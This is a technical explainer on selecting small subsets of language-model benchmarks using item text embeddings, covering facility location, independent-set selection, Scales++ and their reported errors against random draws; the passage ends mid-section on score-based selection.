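# Choosing a Benchmark Subset from Prompt Embeddings, Without Any Model Scores

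## What a benchmark subset must reproduce, and what can be used to choose it

A benchmark for language models is a fixed collection of test questions or tasks with a rule for grading the answers. Each question or task, called an *item*, consists of a prompt, which the model receives, and a reference answer or grading rule, which it does not see. Evaluators commonly run several benchmarks together as a suite and combine the results into one score per model. A benchmark subset is a smaller group of items from the suite that evaluators run instead of the whole suite, using its score to estimate the *full-suite score*. Most methods for choosing the items rely on the results of earlier models. Others use only the text of the items, usually in the form of embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a text model computes from a passage.

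People evaluate on a subset of a benchmark mostly to save money. *EarlyEval* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) lists the cost of one pass over each of five agent benchmarks. An agent here is a language model that works through a task in many steps, running commands and calling tools. One pass over the 500 software-repair tasks of SWE-bench Verified costs between $715 and $935, depending on which of three frontier models is tested, and one over SWE-bench Multimodal costs up to $2,270. A team pays that again whenever it changes the prompt, the software around the model or the model itself, and one development cycle may contain dozens of such runs. For a whole leaderboard, *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2026) reports a cost of about $40,000 for 21,730 agent runs of nine models on nine benchmarks.

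How much computation a subset can save depends on the kind of benchmark. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) reports that cutting computation 100-fold to 200-fold barely changed the ranking of models on HELM, a large 2022 suite of mostly question-and-answer tests. On agent benchmarks, which cost the most per item, the best reduction that kept the ranking was between 2-fold and 3.5-fold, because each task is a long run whose result depends partly on chance.

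### A small response matrix

The raw results of an evaluation form a table called the *response matrix*, with one row per model and one column per item. In the invented example below, 1 marks a correct answer and 0 a wrong one. Items 1 to 4 are algebra questions, and items 5 and 6 are geometry. The last three columns give each model's score on all six items and on two possible subsets.

| Model | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | All six | Items 2, 3, 4 | Items 1, 5, 6 |
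|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 83% | 100% | 67% |
| B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 67% | 67% | 67% |
| C | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 50% | 33% | 67% |
| D | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 33% | 0% | 67% |

A full evaluation of a fifth model would fill all six cells in its row. A subset evaluation would fill three and estimate the full score from them. *Score-based* selection chooses those three items using the four finished rows, which show that every model solves item 1, so it has not helped to rank them, and that only model A solves item 4. *Content-only* selection uses only the text of the six questions in the column headings.

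Ling, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Testing Too Much?*, a survey of 119 papers, put the task in general form. Write $U$ for all the items, $Y_U$ for a model's results on them, and $G$ for the rule that combines those results into the full score, $\theta_{\text{full}} = G(Y_U)$. The evaluator runs only a subset $S$ and applies a recovery rule $R$ to the results, possibly with side information $Z$ such as item text or old scores:

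$$\theta_{\text{comp}} = R(Y_S, Z).$$

The compression succeeds if $\theta_{\text{comp}}$ lies within a chosen tolerance of $\theta_{\text{full}}$ and takes fewer resources to compute. Which items to run and how to turn their results into an estimate are therefore separate decisions, although this is easy to miss with the simplest recovery rule, a plain average.

$G$ is easy to overlook. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes version 5.0.1 of the company's Intelligence Index, a suite in current use with nine evaluations and 5,156 items. One general-knowledge test supplies 3,000 of those items and has 15% of the weight. Another 15% goes to 70 science tasks that models carry out in a computer terminal, so one of those tasks counts about 43 times as much as one knowledge question. A random draw of 100 items from the whole pool would contain, on average, 58 knowledge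 questions and one or two of the terminal science tasks. Its plain average would estimate the unweighted mean of the pool rather than the published index, so evaluators have to settle the weights before they choose any items.

Some small benchmarks are not meant to reproduce a larger one. The same index uses a subset of 40 hard problems from the 70 in CritPt, a science benchmark, and a score on those 40 need not match the score on all 70. Ling and colleagues treat such subsets separately from compression when the aim is a better or different measurement.

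### Scores, order, capabilities and failures

Evaluators may want a subset to preserve each model's score, the models' ranking, the score on each capability, or the failures that would appear in a full run. A subset can preserve one of these without preserving the others.

For scores, the usual yardstick is the *mean absolute error* (MAE), the average size of the gap between subset score $\hat{s}_m$ and full score $s_m$ over $M$ models:

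$$\text{MAE} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} \left|\hat{s}_m - s_m\right|.$$

On items 2, 3 and 4 of the invented table, the gaps are 17, 0, 17 and 33 points, so the MAE is about 17 points. On items 1, 5 and 6, the gaps have the same sizes but opposite signs, so the MAE is the same. However, items 2, 3 and 4 put the four models in the right order, while items 1, 5 and 6 give them all the same score. Ling and colleagues advise evaluators to report the bias (the average signed gap) alongside the MAE, because a common shift in one direction is a different fault from scatter.

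For order, the yardstick is a *rank correlation*, which is 1 when two orderings of the models agree completely. Spearman's version, where no models tie, is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_m d_m^2}{M(M^2-1)},$$

with $d_m$ the number of places by which model $m$ moves between the two orderings. If a subset swapped models B and C and left A and D alone, $\rho$ would be 0.8. With 66 models, swapping the top two leaves $\rho$ at 0.99996. A figure of 0.99 over a long and varied list of models is therefore quite compatible with getting the one comparison that matters wrong, and Ling and colleagues recommend counting the reversals among close models separately.

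A subset can preserve the ranking of models without preserving their scores. In *LLM Benchmark Compression via Maximum Independent Set Prompt Selection on Proximity Graphs*, Kjorvezir, Djukanović and colleagues (2026) reduced a set of 1,000 problems from the mathematics benchmark Omni-MATH to 332 and compared the results of 66 models. The rank correlation with the full set was 0.996, but the accuracies differed by 4.8 points on average. They explain that the selection changed the mix of problems, which can shift the estimates for different models in the same direction. The subset is therefore nearly as good as the full set for deciding which model is better, but comparing its scores with a published leaderboard could be misleading.

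A subset can reproduce a model's overall score but get its capability scores wrong. On items 1, 2 and 5, model B solves two of the three, which matches its full score of 67%. But its algebra score is 100% instead of 75% and its geometry score is 0% instead of 50%, and the two errors cancel in the total. Yao, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in *Coresets Before Score Sets* on a pool of about 61,000 items from 35 benchmarks, with 18 models and five capability categories. With 200 randomly chosen items, the overall scores were off by 7.9% of their value on average and the capability scores by 17.4%.

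Finding failures is another separate goal, because one missed item can matter even when the average is good. Model A's only error is on item 6, so it would appear to make no mistakes if it were run only on items 2, 3 and 4.

### Coverage and representativeness

These aims favor different subsets. For example, if we choose ten items from a pool of 90 algebra items and 10 geometry items, a subset of nine algebra items and one geometry item has *representativeness*, meaning that it has the same proportions as the pool, so its average tends to match the pool's. A subset with five of each has better *coverage*, meaning that it samples every region of the pool well, even regions with few items.

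Suppose a model solves 80% of the algebra items and 40% of the geometry items, so its score on the full benchmark is 76%. If the evaluator picks at random within each subject, the 9/1 subset gives 76% on average and the 5/5 subset gives 60%. The gap would remain if the evaluator added more items in equal shares. Weighting the two subjects by 0.9 and 0.1 would remove it, but then one lucky guess among the five algebra items would raise the estimate by 18 percentage points.

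Suppose instead that the goal is to detect a weakness that shows up on only two of the ten geometry items. The 9/1 subset has a 20% chance of including at least one of them, while the 5/5 subset has a 78% chance. Which subset is better therefore depends on its purpose.

The same trade-off appears in real data. Kjorvezir and colleagues applied a rule that keeps as many items as possible while keeping every pair at least a set distance apart in embedding space. From 1,000 items of MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark with 14 subject categories, it kept 281. The share of mathematics fell from 12.5% to 6.4%, and the share of biology rose from 5.9% to 11.7%, although the rule made no use of subject labels. An equal split would have given each subject 7.1%, so biology ended up with more than an equal share. A model that is strong in mathematics and weak in biology would score lower on this subset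 than on the original 1,000 items simply because the mix of subjects changed.

### What a selector can look at

Ling and colleagues sort the methods by when evaluators fix the items and what information the methods use. Content-based methods need only a sampling rule or the items' own text and metadata. Historical-response methods also use a response matrix from earlier models. Target-conditioned methods first collect an easily obtained signal from the model under test, such as its results on a small probe, and then fix a batch of items for that model. Cross-benchmark methods reduce several benchmarks together and sometimes skip whole benchmarks, predicting the missing scores. The two adaptive families use results as they arrive, one to pick the next item and the other to decide when to stop.

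The survey's labels overlap a little. Yao and colleagues choose items by text alone, but the survey lists their method as cross-benchmark because it draws on 35 benchmarks at once. The survey also counts random draws as content-based because they need no past results. That makes sense for grouping methods by whether they need past results, but it is less helpful for judging embeddings, because a random draw ignores the text and an evaluator wants to know whether using the text helps.

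To use the text, a selector needs a measure of how alike two items are. An embedding model turns each passage into a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, and its training pushes passages of similar meaning towards similar lists. The standard comparison between two such lists $u$ and $v$ is *cosine similarity*:

$$\cos(u,v) = \frac{\sum_i u_i v_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i u_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i v_i^2}}.$$

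This is the cosine of the angle between the two lists, drawn as arrows from a common origin, and it does not depend on the arrows' lengths. It is 1 for arrows in the same direction, 0 for arrows at right angles and −1 for arrows in opposite directions. For example, (3, 4) and (4, 3) have a cosine of 24/25, or 0.96, while (3, 4) and (4, −3) have a cosine of 0.

The evaluator decides what goes into the passage. Yao and colleagues join the prompt to the reference material, so that a mathematics item includes its final answer and a coding item includes its tests or solution, and they set any negative cosine to zero. The calculation doesn't use any model's results on the items. A high cosine means that two texts are similar, but showing that models tend to pass or fail both items requires separate evidence.

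### The error of a random draw

A selector that reads text or past scores has a rival that reads neither. In a *random draw* of $k$ items from a pool of $N$, every group of $k$ items has the same chance of selection. If a model solves a fraction $p$ of the whole pool, its score on the draw has a standard error (the typical distance from $p$ over many repeated draws) of

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{k}\times\frac{N-k}{N-1}}.$$

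The left-hand factor is the ordinary variance of an average of $k$ right-or-wrong results. The right-hand factor reduces that variance because the draw uses up part of a finite pool, and it reaches zero when $k = N$. For $N = 1000$, $k = 100$ and $p = 0.6$, the left-hand factor is 0.24/100 = 0.0024 and the right-hand factor is 900/999, or about 0.90. The standard error is the square root of their product, about 4.6 points, so roughly 95 draws in 100 would give this model a score between 51% and 69%.

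The evaluator does not know $p$ beforehand, but this hardly matters, since the worst case ($p = 0.5$) gives 4.7 points. The standard error depends far more on the number of items drawn than on the fraction of the pool they make up. Drawing 100 items from a larger pool of 61,000 gives a standard error of 4.9 points, while drawing 400 from the pool of 1,000 reduces it to 1.9 points.

A subset estimates the gap between two models more accurately than it estimates a single score, provided both models take the same items. Suppose a second model solves 55% of the pool, and that the better model alone solves 10% of the items and the weaker model alone solves 5%. On a shared draw of 100 items, the standard error of the difference is about 3.6 points, compared with 6.6 points if each model had its own draw. The error is smaller because an unusually hard draw lowers both scores together. Even so, when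 the true gap is 5 points, a standard error of 3.6 points means the weaker model will sometimes score higher.

All of this treats the full-suite score as the target. *New Report* (February 2026), from the US standards institute NIST, distinguishes accuracy on a benchmark's fixed questions from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. When the target is the wider population, the shrinking factor no longer applies, and even the full run of 1,000 items has a standard error, about 1.5 points in this example if the items are a random sample of that population. Requiring a subset to match the full score to within half a point makes sense for someone who must reproduce a leaderboard, but is excessive for someone who uses it as a rough guide to ability.

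Supporters of choosing items by content argue that a new benchmark has text before it has any results. They add that a rule such as facility location, which seeks a close match in the subset for every item in the pool, can make a small subset cover the whole pool. Supporters of using past scores reply that earlier models' results show directly which items behave alike or separate strong models from weak ones. They add that item response theory, a statistical model of item difficulty and model ability, can estimate the full score from a few well-chosen answers. Supporters of random sampling, perhaps done separately within each subject, point out that its error has a known size that does not depend on an embedding model or on new models behaving like old ones.

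## The case for choosing by content alone

No benchmark has a response matrix on the day of its release, and a company's private benchmark for its own product may never have results from more than a few models. An evaluator who wants to use past scores to choose a subset therefore has to produce them first. *Scales++* (Bean, Seedat and colleagues, 2025) calls this the cold-start problem and lists how many models three earlier methods needed to run in full: at least 10 for anchor points, 319 for tinyBenchmarks and more than 5,000 for metabench. At $715 per pass, the lowest price that Shi and colleagues list for SWE-bench Verified, 10 full runs would cost about $7,000 and 319 would cost about $228,000. Smaller models are cheaper to run, but needing hundreds of full runs would still undermine the purpose of choosing a subset, which is to avoid full runs.

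Teams run benchmarks all the time, but *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) reports that evaluators routinely discard item-level results once they have the aggregate score. The paper introduces OpenEval, an archive of item-level results with 10.7 million responses from 444 models. Even in OpenEval, each dataset has results from only 11 to 252 models, fewer than the 319 behind tinyBenchmarks. The paper proposes that developers routinely publish item-level results. If they did, this argument for content-only selection would weaken for public benchmarks, but not for new or private ones.

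Another argument is that embeddings are stable, because an item's text stays the same whichever models exist. By contrast, Yao and colleagues found that item descriptions fitted to past scores shifted when they changed the models that produced those scores. Kjorvezir and colleagues add that an evaluator can build a text-based subset once and reuse it for any future model, whereas a subset built from responses remains tied to the models that gave them. Bean and colleagues argue that choosing by past scores relies on a fragile assumption, that future models will fail where their predecessors failed.

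Yao and colleagues also distrust the evidence for score-based methods. Large public response matrices exist mainly for old benchmarks such as MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge from 2020, and their questions have had years to leak into training data. A method may work well on such a matrix partly because of this leakage.

These arguments show that text is available and stable. A separate premise is that items with similar text also get similar results, and facility location turns this premise directly into a selection rule.

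### Facility location

The name comes from a planning problem: where should a firm put $k$ warehouses so that every customer has one nearby? In benchmark selection every item in the pool is a customer, the chosen items are the warehouses, and similarity of text takes the place of nearness. Machine-learning researchers had already used the rule to choose training examples, as in *An Experimental Design Framework for Label-Efficient Supervised Finetuning of Large Language Models* (2024). Yao and colleagues apply it to test items. For a pool $V$ and a chosen subset $A$, they maximize

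$$f(A) = \sum_{i \in V} \max_{j \in A} w_{ij}, \qquad w_{ij} = \max(0, \cos(e_i, e_j)),$$

where $e_i$ is the embedding of item $i$. Each item in the pool contributes its similarity to the closest chosen item, and the other chosen items add nothing for it.

The embedded text depends on the benchmark. For SWE-bench, it is the description of the software bug followed by the patch that fixed it. For Terminal-Bench, a set of tasks in a computer terminal, it is the instruction followed by a working solution script. For IFEval, which tests whether models follow formatting instructions, it is the prompt followed by the list of constraints that the grading program checks. For InfoBench, it includes the yes-or-no questions that graders use. For four benchmarks, including the coding tests Aider Polyglot and OJBench, it is only the prompt. The model Qwen3-Embedding-4B then turns up to 8,192 tokens (word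 pieces) of each text into an embedding. The added material can separate two items with similar prompts, such as two similar bug reports with quite different fixes, but it also limits reproducing the selection to people who have the answers.

Checking every possible subset is impractical even for a small pool, so Yao and colleagues use a greedy algorithm. It starts with an empty subset and repeatedly adds whichever item raises $f$ the most. The example below chooses two prompts from five invented ones. Each cell gives the similarity between the prompts in its row and column.

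| No. | Prompt | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Solve 3x + 5 = 20 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| 2 | Solve 2x − 7 = 9 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| 3 | A rectangle of width 4 and length x + 2 has area 28. Find x | 0.7 | 0.6 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| 4 | Find the area of a triangle with base 6 and height 4 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 1 | 0.8 |
| 5 | Find the area of a circle with radius 3 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 1 |
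| | Column total | 2.9 | 2.8 | 3.3 | 2.8 | 2.4 |

Before we choose any prompts, each prompt's value is its column total. Prompt 3 has the highest, 3.3, because it mixes algebra with geometry and so is somewhat similar to every other prompt. After we choose it, the five prompts' highest similarities to a chosen prompt are 0.7, 0.6, 1, 0.6 and 0.4. Adding prompt 4 would raise the fourth from 0.6 to 1 and the fifth from 0.4 to 0.8, a total gain of 0.8. Prompt 5 would also gain 0.8, while prompts 1 and 2 would gain 0.6 each. If we break the tie in favor of the lower number, the algorithm returns prompts 3 and 4, with $f = 4.1$.

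Prompts 1 and 4 would have reached 4.4. Prompt 3 is the best single representative of the pool, but when there is room for two prompts, one algebra prompt and one geometry prompt represent it better. The greedy algorithm still keeps prompt 3 because it never removes a prompt it has chosen.

There is a limit to how badly this can go. Prompt 4 would have added 2.8 as the first pick but added only 0.8 as the second, and facility location always behaves this way: the more items a subset already has, the less a given new item can add. Mathematicians call functions with this property *submodular*. Let $f^*$ be the highest value that any $k$ items can reach. At any stage, adding all $k$ items of that best subset would bring the total to at least $f^*$. Because of diminishing returns, their separate gains must sum to at least the remaining gap, so at least one of them closes $1/k$ of it, and the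 greedy pick does at least as well. After $k$ picks the gap is therefore at most

$$\left(1-\frac{1}{k}\right)^{k} f^* \le \frac{f^*}{e} \approx 0.37 f^*,$$

which means that the greedy subset always reaches at least $1 - 1/e$, or about 63%, of the best possible value. In the example it reached 93%. The guarantee is about $f$, however, and puts no limit on the error in a model's score.

### Making the rule work on a large pool

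A table of similarities for all 61,498 items in Yao and colleagues' pool would have 3.8 billion cells and take up about 15 gigabytes. Facility location has a known weakness in that its memory use grows with the square of the pool size, and the documentation of *apricot* (2019), a Python library for this kind of selection, warns that this rules out large datasets. Another, subtler problem with the full table is that most items have some similarity to most others, so the first few picks collect nearly all of the attainable value and later gains become several orders of magnitude smaller. This happened to a mild degree with the five prompts, where the first pick alone reached 3.3 out of a possible 4.4.

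Yao and colleagues deal with both problems by *sparsification*: in each row they keep only the $t$ largest similarities and set the rest to zero, with

$$t = \left\lceil \frac{\alpha n}{k} \right\rceil$$

for a pool of $n$ items and a budget of $k$. The ratio $n/k$ is the number of items that each chosen item would represent if all had equal shares, about 307 for a subset of 200. The parameter $\alpha$ makes the kept neighborhood larger or smaller than that. With $\alpha = 1$ the table would shrink from 3.8 billion cells to about 19 million.

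In the small example $n/k$ is 2.5, so $\alpha = 0.8$ gives $t = 2$. Each row keeps its own 1 and the entry for its closest neighbor, and the column totals become 2.6, 1.9, 1.0, 1.8 and 1.8. Prompt 3 falls from the top to the bottom because it is no other prompt's closest neighbor. The algorithm picks prompt 1 and then prompt 4, which is also the best pair on the full table. With $\alpha = 0.4$, each row would keep only its own 1, every prompt would have the same total, and the choice would be arbitrary. Setting $\alpha = 2$ would restore the full table. Yao and colleagues observe both extremes in their real data.

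They set $\alpha$ by trying values and keeping the one that gives the lowest capability error on 12 of their 18 models. So the published procedure does use model scores, but only to set $\alpha$. A team with a new benchmark would have no model scores to tune it with and would have to use a value from elsewhere.

The last modification sets the similarity between items from different benchmarks to zero, so that a mathematics problem in one benchmark cannot represent a similar problem in another. If prompts 1 to 3 came from one benchmark and prompts 4 and 5 from another, prompt 3's similarity to the geometry questions would not count, and the algorithm would again choose prompts 1 and 4. This is meant to stop the subset from concentrating on one benchmark, but it doesn't guarantee that every benchmark is included. The 30 problems of AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, can add at most 30 to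 $f$, while MMLU has 14,042 items to represent. Yet when Yao and colleagues compute a model's overall score, they weight every benchmark with at least one chosen item equally and leave out any benchmark with none.

Facility location falls between coverage and representativeness. Because $f$ is a sum over the whole pool, the first picks come from large groups of items. But one item per cluster is enough to satisfy the rule, so dense regions do not get extra places, a property that *MILO* (2023), a method for choosing training data, relies on. Suppose a benchmark contains 1,000 near-copies, all with a similarity of 0.95 to the first pick. Another pick from that group can add at most 50 to $f$. A pick from a separate group of 80 items, with an average similarity of 0.7 to its most central member, can add 56, so the second pick goes to the smaller group. Each group then has one item in the subset,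 although the first is more than twelve times as large. Yao and colleagues take a plain average of the chosen items within each benchmark, which gives the two groups the same weight. Weighting each chosen item by the number of items it represents would correct for this.

### The results on 35 benchmarks

Yao and colleagues tested the method on their full pool, whose benchmarks cover tool use, coding, instruction following, knowledge and mathematics. The 18 models included GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet. About 4% of the 1.1 million results were missing, and they filled the gaps with estimates. They split the models into three groups of six, and in each round tuned the methods on two groups and measured the error on the third. The subsets had 70 to 200 items, at most a third of one percent of the pool.

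They compared facility location with several other rules that use the same embeddings:

- *k-center* keeps adding the item that is farthest from everything chosen so far, which leads it to outliers.
- *k-means* divides the pool into $k$ clusters and takes the item nearest to the center of each.
- A *determinantal point process* (DPP) favors subsets whose embeddings point in different directions, as measured by the determinant of their similarity table. For two items with cosine $c$ the determinant is $1 - c^2$, so near-copies with a cosine of 0.9 get 0.19 and unlike items with a cosine of 0.2 get 0.96.

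The table gives the average error as a percentage of the true score. If a model's true score on a capability is 50%, an error of 14% is 7 points. The two DPP rows differ in how they compute similarity, and the mutual-information version also scores a subset higher when it has more in common with the items left out.

| Method | Overall error, 80 items | Overall error, 200 items | Capability error, 80 items | Capability error, 200 items |
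|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facility location | 5.0% | 5.3% | 14.1% | 11.3% |
| Random draw | 8.4% | 7.9% | 21.3% | 17.4% |
| k-means | 8.0% | 6.1% | 25.4% | 14.1% |
| k-center | 13.9% | 10.6% | 29.0% | 15.0% |
| DPP, covariance | 7.7% | 7.5% | 26.6% | 15.9% |
| DPP, dot product with mutual information | 6.0% | 4.8% | 24.4% | 20.2% |

With 80 items, facility location had about 40% less overall error and a third less capability error than the random draw. It had the lowest error of any method on both measures, including methods that used the response matrix. It also had the lowest errors with 120 and 160 items. With 200 items, the mutual-information DPP had slightly lower overall error (4.8% against 5.3%), a difference well within the uncertainty. But its capability error was 20.2%, higher than the random draw's, so its low overall error came partly from errors that canceled out.

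With 80 items, every rule in the table based on embeddings, except facility location, had a higher capability error than the random draw. All the embedding-based rules had access to the same text, so the text alone cannot explain why facility location did well. Choosing by content can therefore be worse than choosing at random, depending on the rule.

Facility location's advantage over the random draw is probably real for these models. With 80 items, the gap in overall error is 3.4 percentage points, and the standard errors are 1.5 points for facility location and 0.5 for the random draw. However, these standard errors describe variation between groups of models. Facility location always returns the same subset for a given $\alpha$, so each budget tests at most three subsets, all from one pool, and the standard errors would not reflect a lucky match between rule and pool. The advantage held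 across most of the 27 budgets, but subsets of neighboring sizes probably share many items. The random draw was also a weak baseline if it ignored benchmark boundaries, because a 30-item benchmark counts as much in this suite as one with 14,042 items.

Increasing the subset from 80 to 200 items reduced facility location's capability error but not its overall error. Based on these figures, anyone who mainly wants the overall score would have no reason to run the extra 120 items.

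Yao and colleagues also tested facility location without the barrier between benchmarks. It still beat the random draw at every budget, so its advantage does not depend entirely on that barrier. In another comparison, they kept facility location but replaced the text embeddings with item descriptions fitted to past scores. This raised the overall error with 80 items from 5.0% to 14.1%. The capability error with 200 items was about the same, at 10.7% with the fitted descriptions and 11.3% with text embeddings, which can be computed without testing any models.

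The same idea extends to whole benchmarks. Smola (2026), in *Submodular Benchmark Selection*, had applied facility location to tables of recorded benchmark scores, and Yao and colleagues built a version that needs only text. For two benchmarks with item sets $A$ and $B$, they compute the overlap

$$I_f(A;B) = f(A) + f(B) - f(A \cup B),$$

which is large when both sets cover the same part of the embedding space, and divide it by the smaller of $f(A)$ and $f(B)$. Greedy selection on these overlaps starts with MMLU, followed by BFCL, a test of calling software functions, and LiveCodeBench v6, a test of programming. Close relatives of benchmarks already on the list end up near the bottom: MMLU-Pro is 25th although it is the second-largest benchmark in the pool, and AIME 2024 is 34th out of 35, after AIME 2025 in eighth place. The order is sensible as a guide to duplicated subject matter. It says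 less about duplicated results, since MMLU-Pro exists precisely because its authors wanted harder questions on the subjects that MMLU covers.

### Keeping the chosen items apart

Facility location looks for items with many close neighbors. Kjorvezir and colleagues start from the opposite concern, which is that two chosen items might duplicate each other. They draw a *proximity graph* with one node per prompt and connect two prompts whenever the distance between their embeddings is at most a threshold $\theta$. They then look for the largest group of prompts with no connection between any two of them, which mathematicians call a *maximum independent set*. Write $x_i = 1$ if prompt $i$ is in the subset and $x_i = 0$ if it is not. The task is then

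$$\max \sum_i x_i \quad \text{subject to} \quad x_i + x_j \le 1 \text{ for every connected pair } (i, j).$$

No two chosen prompts can be closer than $\theta$, which a random draw cannot promise.

If distance is one minus similarity and the threshold is 0.35, the graph of the five prompts connects prompt 1 to prompts 2 and 3, and prompt 4 to prompt 5. A simple greedy method repeatedly picks the prompt with the fewest connections and deletes its neighbors. Prompts 2 to 5 tie with one connection each. The method takes prompt 2 and deletes prompt 1, then takes prompt 3, which has no connections left, and finally takes prompt 4 and deletes prompt 5. This leaves prompts 2, 3 and 4, and no larger set is possible.

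Facility location picks Prompt 1 first on the sparsified table because it is the closest neighbor of two other prompts. The independent set leaves it out because including it would exclude both of them. Central items represent their neighbors well but exclude many of them from an independent set, so the two methods can treat the same item differently even when the embeddings are identical.

The evaluator sets the threshold, and the resulting graph determines the size of the subset. In the example, raising the threshold to 0.45 connects prompt 3 to prompts 2 and 4, and the largest independent set shrinks to two. Kjorvezir and colleagues set $\theta$ as a percentile of the distances between randomly drawn pairs. At the 20th percentile, the level they recommend, the closest fifth of all pairs count as redundant, and the method keeps between 26% and 37% of the items on the four benchmarks they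 tested. They see it as an advantage that nobody has to choose a size in advance. But an evaluator with money for exactly 100 items would have to adjust the threshold until the method kept about that many.

Finding the largest independent set is hard in general. On graphs of 1,000 prompts, an exact solver took 30 to 120 seconds, while the greedy method took less than a second. Embedding all four benchmarks with three large models took 53 minutes on two GPUs. Both steps need to be done only once. The resulting subset is fixed, has no near-duplicates and has a more even mix of subjects, but on average its ranking of models was no closer to the full benchmark's ranking than that of a random subset of the same size.

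Kjorvezir and colleagues recommend an 8-billion-parameter Qwen embedding model and standardized Euclidean distance, which scales each coordinate by its spread. They chose these by ranking 216 combinations of settings by how well the resulting subsets reproduced the order of 66 models. Model scores therefore guided the choice of settings here too, but in this case there is some evidence that the settings could be reused for a new benchmark. When they ranked the combinations on three benchmarks and compared that ranking with the one on the fourth, Kendall's tau (1 for identical orders, 0 for unrelated ones) was between 0.60 and 0.76.

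Someone who has already seen the results could also abuse the many settings by trying embeddings and thresholds until a favored model comes out ahead, then presenting the subset as a neutral choice based on content. Kjorvezir and colleagues recommend that the benchmark's curator fix and publish every setting before evaluating any models.

### Rating what each item demands

A general text embedding mostly reflects an item's topic, so two algebra problems can be close together even if one takes a single step and the other takes twenty. Bean and colleagues therefore replace the embedding with ratings of what answering the item requires. Their method, Scales++, uses 16 scales from earlier work by Zhou and colleagues, including logical reasoning, quantitative reasoning, verbal comprehension and knowledge of social science. For each scale, GPT-4o uses a rubric to give the item a level from 0 to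 5. On the attention scale, for example, asking whether Madrid is the capital of Spain is level 0, and finding ten blue suitcases in a live video of a busy airport is level 4.

The 16 ratings form a short embedding that a person can read. Bean and colleagues drop any scale on which all the items have the same level, compress the rest to three dimensions, divide the items into $k$ clusters with k-means and choose the item nearest to each center. One of their two estimates of the full score is an average of the results on the chosen items, with each item weighted by the size of its cluster.

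The other uses the ratings to predict the items that the model did not take. For each scale, Bean and colleagues fit a curve (a logistic regression) that gives the chance of a correct answer at each level, based on the model's results on the chosen items. They also add made-up failures at level 20, far above the real maximum of 5, so that the curve slopes downwards even when there are few data points. The prediction for an item is the average over the 16 curves. To combine the two estimates, they give the weighted average a weight of

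$$\lambda = \frac{\hat{b}^2}{\hat{b}^2 + \hat{v}}$$

and the curves the remainder, where $\hat{b}$ is the estimated bias of the curves and $\hat{v}$ is the estimated variance of the weighted average. If the curves seem to be off by 1 point and the weighted average has a standard error of 3 points, $\lambda$ is 0.1 and the curves get 90% of the weight.

None of these steps uses other models' past results. The ratings come from the text of the items, and the curves come from the tested model's own answers. Bean and colleagues did use a leaderboard's scores to compare k-means with two other clustering methods, which had errors about 35% and 47% higher. As with the two embedding methods, the selection needs no scores, but scores supported a decision about its design.

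Their main test used the Open LLM Leaderboard, a collection of six older benchmarks with 28,659 items. They count costs in calls to a language model. For a pool of $N$ items, a subset of $k$ and $\ell$ calls per item to prepare the selection, evaluating $m$ models costs

$$\text{Cost}(m) = km + \ell N.$$

Scales++ needs 16 calls per item, or about 459,000 for this pool. Running some 300 models to fit an item response model needs 300 calls per item, or 8.6 million, nearly 19 times as many. With a subset of 143 items, Scales++ takes fewer total calls than full runs from the 17th model, and the approach with 300 past models does so from the 302nd. This comparison counts the calls for the past runs, but for this leaderboard the results of more than 5,000 models were already public, and Bean and colleagues used them to test their method.

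A cheaper version, Scales++ Lite, replaces GPT-4o with a small neural network that predicts the ratings. Bean and colleagues trained the network on 8,000 prompts that GPT-4o had rated, and it processed the whole leaderboard in less than 20 minutes. Its inputs are the internal representations that an open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, computes from each prompt. Scales++ Lite is therefore an embedding method, but it is trained to focus on an item's demands rather than its topic.

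With 143 items, half a percent of the pool, Scales++ predicted the full score with a mean absolute error of 2.9 points. Bean and colleagues state that this is 63% lower than the error of a random draw, which implies an error of nearly 8 points for the draw. Other results in the same paper show much smaller differences between the methods. In these, with half a percent of the items, the error was 2.7 points for the random draw, 2.8 for Scales++ and 2.4 for Scales++ Lite. In the same order, the errors were 2.1, 1.9 and 2.3 points with one percent of the items, and 1.4, 1.4 and 1.5 with two percent.

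For a model that solves 60% of the items, the sampling formula gives a random draw of 143 a standard error of about 4.1 points, which corresponds to an average absolute error of about 3.3. This roughly matches the smaller figure for the random draw. An error near 8 points suggests a cause other than chance, perhaps that the draw and the leaderboard weighted the six benchmarks differently. Scales++ therefore seems to have been about as accurate as a random draw of the same size.

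Results on the individual benchmarks are just as mixed. With one percent of the items, Scales++ had an error of 8.6 points on Winogrande, a test of common sense, against 10.3 for the random draw. On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, its error was 18.6 points against 13.1. One percent of TruthfulQA is only eight questions, so neither figure is strong evidence about the method.

Bean and colleagues also tested the claim that past scores transfer badly to new kinds of models. The score-based methods used results from just 16 ordinary, dense models to predict the scores of 32 mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of their network for each word. Scales++, which selects items by content and uses no past scores, had an average error of 2.0 points, slightly worse than the 1.8 points from clustering items by past scores.

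## The case for choosing by recorded scores

A subset works if models' results on it match their results on the full suite, so supporters of recorded scores use results to choose the items. If earlier models have already taken every item, their answers show which items behave alike, and nobody has to assume that similar wording leads to similar results. The invented response matrix below shows how much similarity in wording can differ from similarity in results. Its rows are questions rather than models, so that the text fits, and its last five columns are models that have already taken the test.

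| No. | Question | V | W | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A fence is 20 metres long and costs 3 dollars a metre. What does it cost? | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | A fence is 20 metres long, with a post every 2 metres and one at each end. How many posts does it have? | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
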